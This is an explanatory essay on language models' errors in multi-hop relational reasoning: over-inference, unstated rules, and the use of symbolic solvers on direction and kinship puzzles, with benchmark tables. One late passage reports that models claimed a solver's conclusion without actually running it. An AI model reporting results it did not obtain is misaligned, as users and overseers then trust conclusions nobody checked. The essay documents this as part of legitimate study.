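Order matters for "boss of" and "husband of", but not for one step left and one step up on a grid, which lead to the same square in either order. A model that swaps the relations should therefore answer the question about Sam as if they were reversed, but make no extra mistakes on the grid. A model that guesses would make mistakes on both.

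One can test whether a model neglects a path by assigning numbers to the effects. Suppose the extra cars slow traffic by 5 km/h, while the new lane speeds it up by 0, 3 or 8 km/h. Traffic gets slower in the first two cases and 3 km/h faster in the last. A model that follows only the chain through the extra cars will answer "slower" every time.

A model's handling of missing rules is best tested with an invented relation, because the model can't have learned anything about it. Suppose x glims y and y glims z, and the model is asked whether x glims z. If the prompt says that glimming always carries over, the correct answer is "yes". If it says that glimming never carries over, the answer is "no", and if it gives no rule, the answer is "undetermined". A model that assumes glimming carries over unless told otherwise will answer "yes", "no" and "yes", while a model that agrees with everything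 will answer "yes" all three times.

*Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024) used a related design, including a test in which half the puzzles had no answer. For example, the model is told that Jessica is a lion and that deer are afraid of lions, but not what lions are afraid of. When asked what Jessica is afraid of, it should reply "Not mentioned". GPT-3.5 solved nearly all the answerable puzzles, so most of its mistakes must have been answers to the unanswerable ones.

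Software can already sort some errors by type. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, compared each step of models' written reasoning about families with a table of kinship rules. Their program labels a faulty step as a wrong rule, a failure to invert a relation before combining it, a conclusion in the wrong direction, or an invented premise. Kinship puzzles contain no lost quantifiers or opposing paths, so even a full count of these labels would cover only some of the five faults. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) has a longer list of errors in translating English into logic, including confusing "every" with "some" and reversing an "if-then" statement. The list's entry for reversal comes from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people make that mistake too.

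Guessing produces a different pattern of wrong answers than a shared fault does. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to puzzles about directions. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, so two models that both guessed wrong should agree about one time in seven, while models with a shared fault should agree more often. On short puzzles, the models tended to fail on the same questions. On long ones, their wrong answers seldom matched, and McPheat and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models were guessing. Ontology can mark such answers as wrong, but it can't explain them further.

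### When "yes" is a fair reading

Some of these answers may not be errors. A buyer who asks whether the door handles are part of the house wants to know whether the seller will take them away, and the right answer is "yes". Someone who asks whether a late bus caused a friend to lose his job may only want to know whether it played some role. People use "part" and "cause" loosely, so it is reasonable for a model trained on their writing to do the same. If a researcher marks its "yes" as wrong, the test measures only whether the answer fits the researcher's unstated definition.

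This objection is serious for tests in ordinary language. The handle is part of the house in Varzi's broad sense, and the answer "yes" is wrong only if "part" is meant in a restricted sense. The objection is weaker for the ring or the pistons, because those conclusions do not follow on any ordinary reading.

A researcher can meet the objection by stating the definition in the prompt, for example that x is a functional part of y only if x acts directly on something that matters to how y works. If a model still infers that the handle is a functional part of the house, loose usage doesn't excuse the error.

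Comparing answers with and without the definition also gives a rough measure of how much loose usage matters. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 unlicensed chains without the definition and 15 with it. Those 15 are over-inferences, but the other 45 are harder to classify because the definition may also work as a reminder to look for exceptions, as the mention of marriage did for people reasoning about blood relatives. A third prompt that only warns that some relations do not carry over would show the effect of a reminder alone. The test also needs licensed chains, since the definition might make the model answer "no" more often in general.

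A model could follow every stated definition perfectly and still mislead the many users who never state one, because it may assume a different definition from the one they have in mind. A stated definition may also be a bad one. If a prompt stipulates that dependence is causation and that causation is transitive, the model should conclude that the boulder caused the hiker's survival.

### Letting a program do the chaining

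Another remedy is to have the model translate the text into formal statements and let a solver, a program that applies fixed rules, chain them together. Cohn and Blackwell note that a conventional logic program would answer such questions quickly and reliably but could not cope with varied wording, which language models handle well.

Much of the evidence comes from puzzles about directions. For *StepGame* (2022), crowd workers described pictures of two objects, and the researchers turned their descriptions into sentence templates. Each story joins several such sentences, and the question is where one object lies relative to another. With a solver, it works like this:

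1. The model translates "J is at O's 6 o'clock" into below(J, O), and does the same for every other sentence.
2. The solver gives each object a position on a grid. "Below" means one square down, and "upper right" means one square right and one up.
3. The solver compares the positions of the two objects in the question.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first had to repair the data. They found errors in 14 of the 214 templates, some of which described the wrong direction. These errors affected 8% of one-sentence stories but 54% of ten-sentence stories, because a longer story has more chances to include a bad sentence. On the corrected stories, the solver made a large difference:

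| System | One sentence | Ten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci alone | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-3 Davinci with solver | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3 Curie with solver | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-4 alone | 100% | 25% |

A solver can't make up for bad translation. In a separate test on 200 sentences, the weaker Curie model mistranslated 119 and Davinci mistranslated two. GPT-4 also reached 95% on ten-sentence stories without a solver when prompts guided it to order the links and then calculate coordinates. Li and colleagues tried this on only 20 stories of each length, and the prompts included the definition of the grid rule, which may explain part of the gain.

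StepGame's paths can loop back on themselves, so a ten-sentence story may need fewer than ten steps. McPheat and colleagues ruled out loops and wrote stories of up to 100 steps:

| Steps | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver | o4-mini alone | o4-mini with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% | 36% | 80% |
| 50 | 18% | 60% | 17% | 70% |
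| 100 | 15% | 20% | 7% | 50% |

The two sets of stories differed because half of those for the solver contained irrelevant sentences. These sentences made translation harder, so the comparison probably understates the solver's benefit. With perfect translations, the solver scored 100% at every length, so translation caused every error in the solver columns.

Even rare translation errors add up. If o4-mini translates each sentence correctly 99.3% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, its accuracy should be about 93% for ten sentences, 70% for 50 and 50% for 100. These figures are close to its actual results. GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster than it would have at a constant error rate, so it probably translated each sentence less accurately when there were many.

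Smaller models mostly made syntax errors, such as leaving out the full stop that ends a formal statement, so the solver could not run. Larger models more often wrote statements that were syntactically valid but false, such as turning "A is to the left of B" into left(B, A) or inventing a fact. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates these two kinds of failure for logic puzzles in general. False statements are more dangerous because the user still gets an answer. Sometimes a false statement conflicts with a true one and the solver returns several answers, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

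Solvers also help newer models with family relations. Chen and Ma used CLUTRR, a set of short stories that each ask how two relatives are connected. In one arrangement, the model only extracted the stated relations, and a program combined them using a table of kinship rules. In another, the model wrote out its own reasoning, and the program corrected faulty steps and had the model continue from there. These are the results for chains of eight to ten relations:

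| Model | Alone | Program combines the relations | Program corrects the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14% | 42% | 63% |

For chains of two or three relations, GPT-5.4 scored 89% alone and 93% with either kind of help. Chen and Ma think correcting steps works better on long chains because mistakes in extracting the relations build up. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) also suggests that reading the relations from text is harder than combining them. Its trained component for combining relations is right on every CLUTRR story of five to ten relations when it receives the relations as a graph, but on only about 60% of the longest stories when a small model has to read the text. The best reasoning models outperform that system, so a solver may matter less for them.

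Every question in these tests has a definite answer, so the scores don't show whether a solver prevents over-inference. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this by removing a fact that the answer depends on, and they note that language models often answer anyway. A program that checks whether the answer follows from the remaining facts catches this error because it can't derive the answer. A solver is therefore a good remedy for missing premises and missing rules, as long as the user doesn't then use the model's own answer instead.

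### A solver follows whatever rules it has

The direction puzzles themselves rely on a questionable rule that every step has the same length. In one DecompSR story, a second object is directly below the first, and a third is above and slightly to the right of the second. DeepSeek-R1 answered that the third object is to the upper right of the first, but the answer key has "right". In ordinary English, the third object could be higher than the first, level with it or lower. The key is correct only because the solver applies the equal-length rule, which the prompt does not state, although its worked examples rely on it.

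Of the 56 ways to take two steps in the eight directions without returning to the start, 24 leave the answer open unless the steps are equally long. GPT-4o scored 60% on two-step stories, so many of its errors could be due to the unstated rule that steps are equal in length. Another model, o1, often replied that the story did not contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues counted these replies as wrong because the solver can find an answer, but many would be right in ordinary English. Part of the solver's advantage therefore comes from a built-in convention that the unaided models had to infer.

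Kinship rules have exceptions too. Jwa and colleagues use a rule that your sibling's father is your father. If Tom and Ana are half-siblings with the same mother, a solver with this rule will wrongly derive that Tom's father is Ana's father. The derivation passes the check because the conclusion follows from the rules. Likewise, a solver would apply the Gene Ontology wiki's doubtful rule for "regulates" even where it fails.

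A second check, for contradictory facts, offers only limited protection. Jwa and colleagues can apply it to a fact only if another path connects the same two people or things. This was true of only 2.5% of the facts about named things in the short lists their system selected for two sets of general-knowledge questions.

Gaps in the rules can also let errors through. Chen and Ma's program leaves a step unchanged if its table has no entry for that pair of relations, so an invented conclusion can remain. The table also allows only one result per pair, so it can't record that your father's wife may be either your mother or your stepmother.

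The model may also add false rules while it translates. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts added assumptions that the texts did not support, such as duties that survive the end of an agreement. The solver then treats these assumptions as part of the text, so the over-inference occurs in the translation instead of the chaining. Models also reported, without running the solver, that a statement followed from a text or contradicted it, when the solver, once run, found neither. To prevent this, the software around the model should run the solver and show its output directly.

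Checking the translation with another model helps with familiar subjects. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a step in which a model checks each "all" and "some" against general knowledge, which should catch a rule such as "all animals are mammals". But general knowledge can't show whether a clause in an unfamiliar contract applies to every customer or only some.

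The solver still depends on the model's translation, and gives the right result only if the model distinguishes the two senses of "in". In the example of the ring in the safe, suppose the model writes in(ring, safe) and in(safe, catalogue), and the rules make "in" transitive. The solver will then always derive in(ring, catalogue). If the model writes inside(ring, safe) and listed_in(safe, catalogue) instead, no rule joins the two statements and the solver derives nothing.
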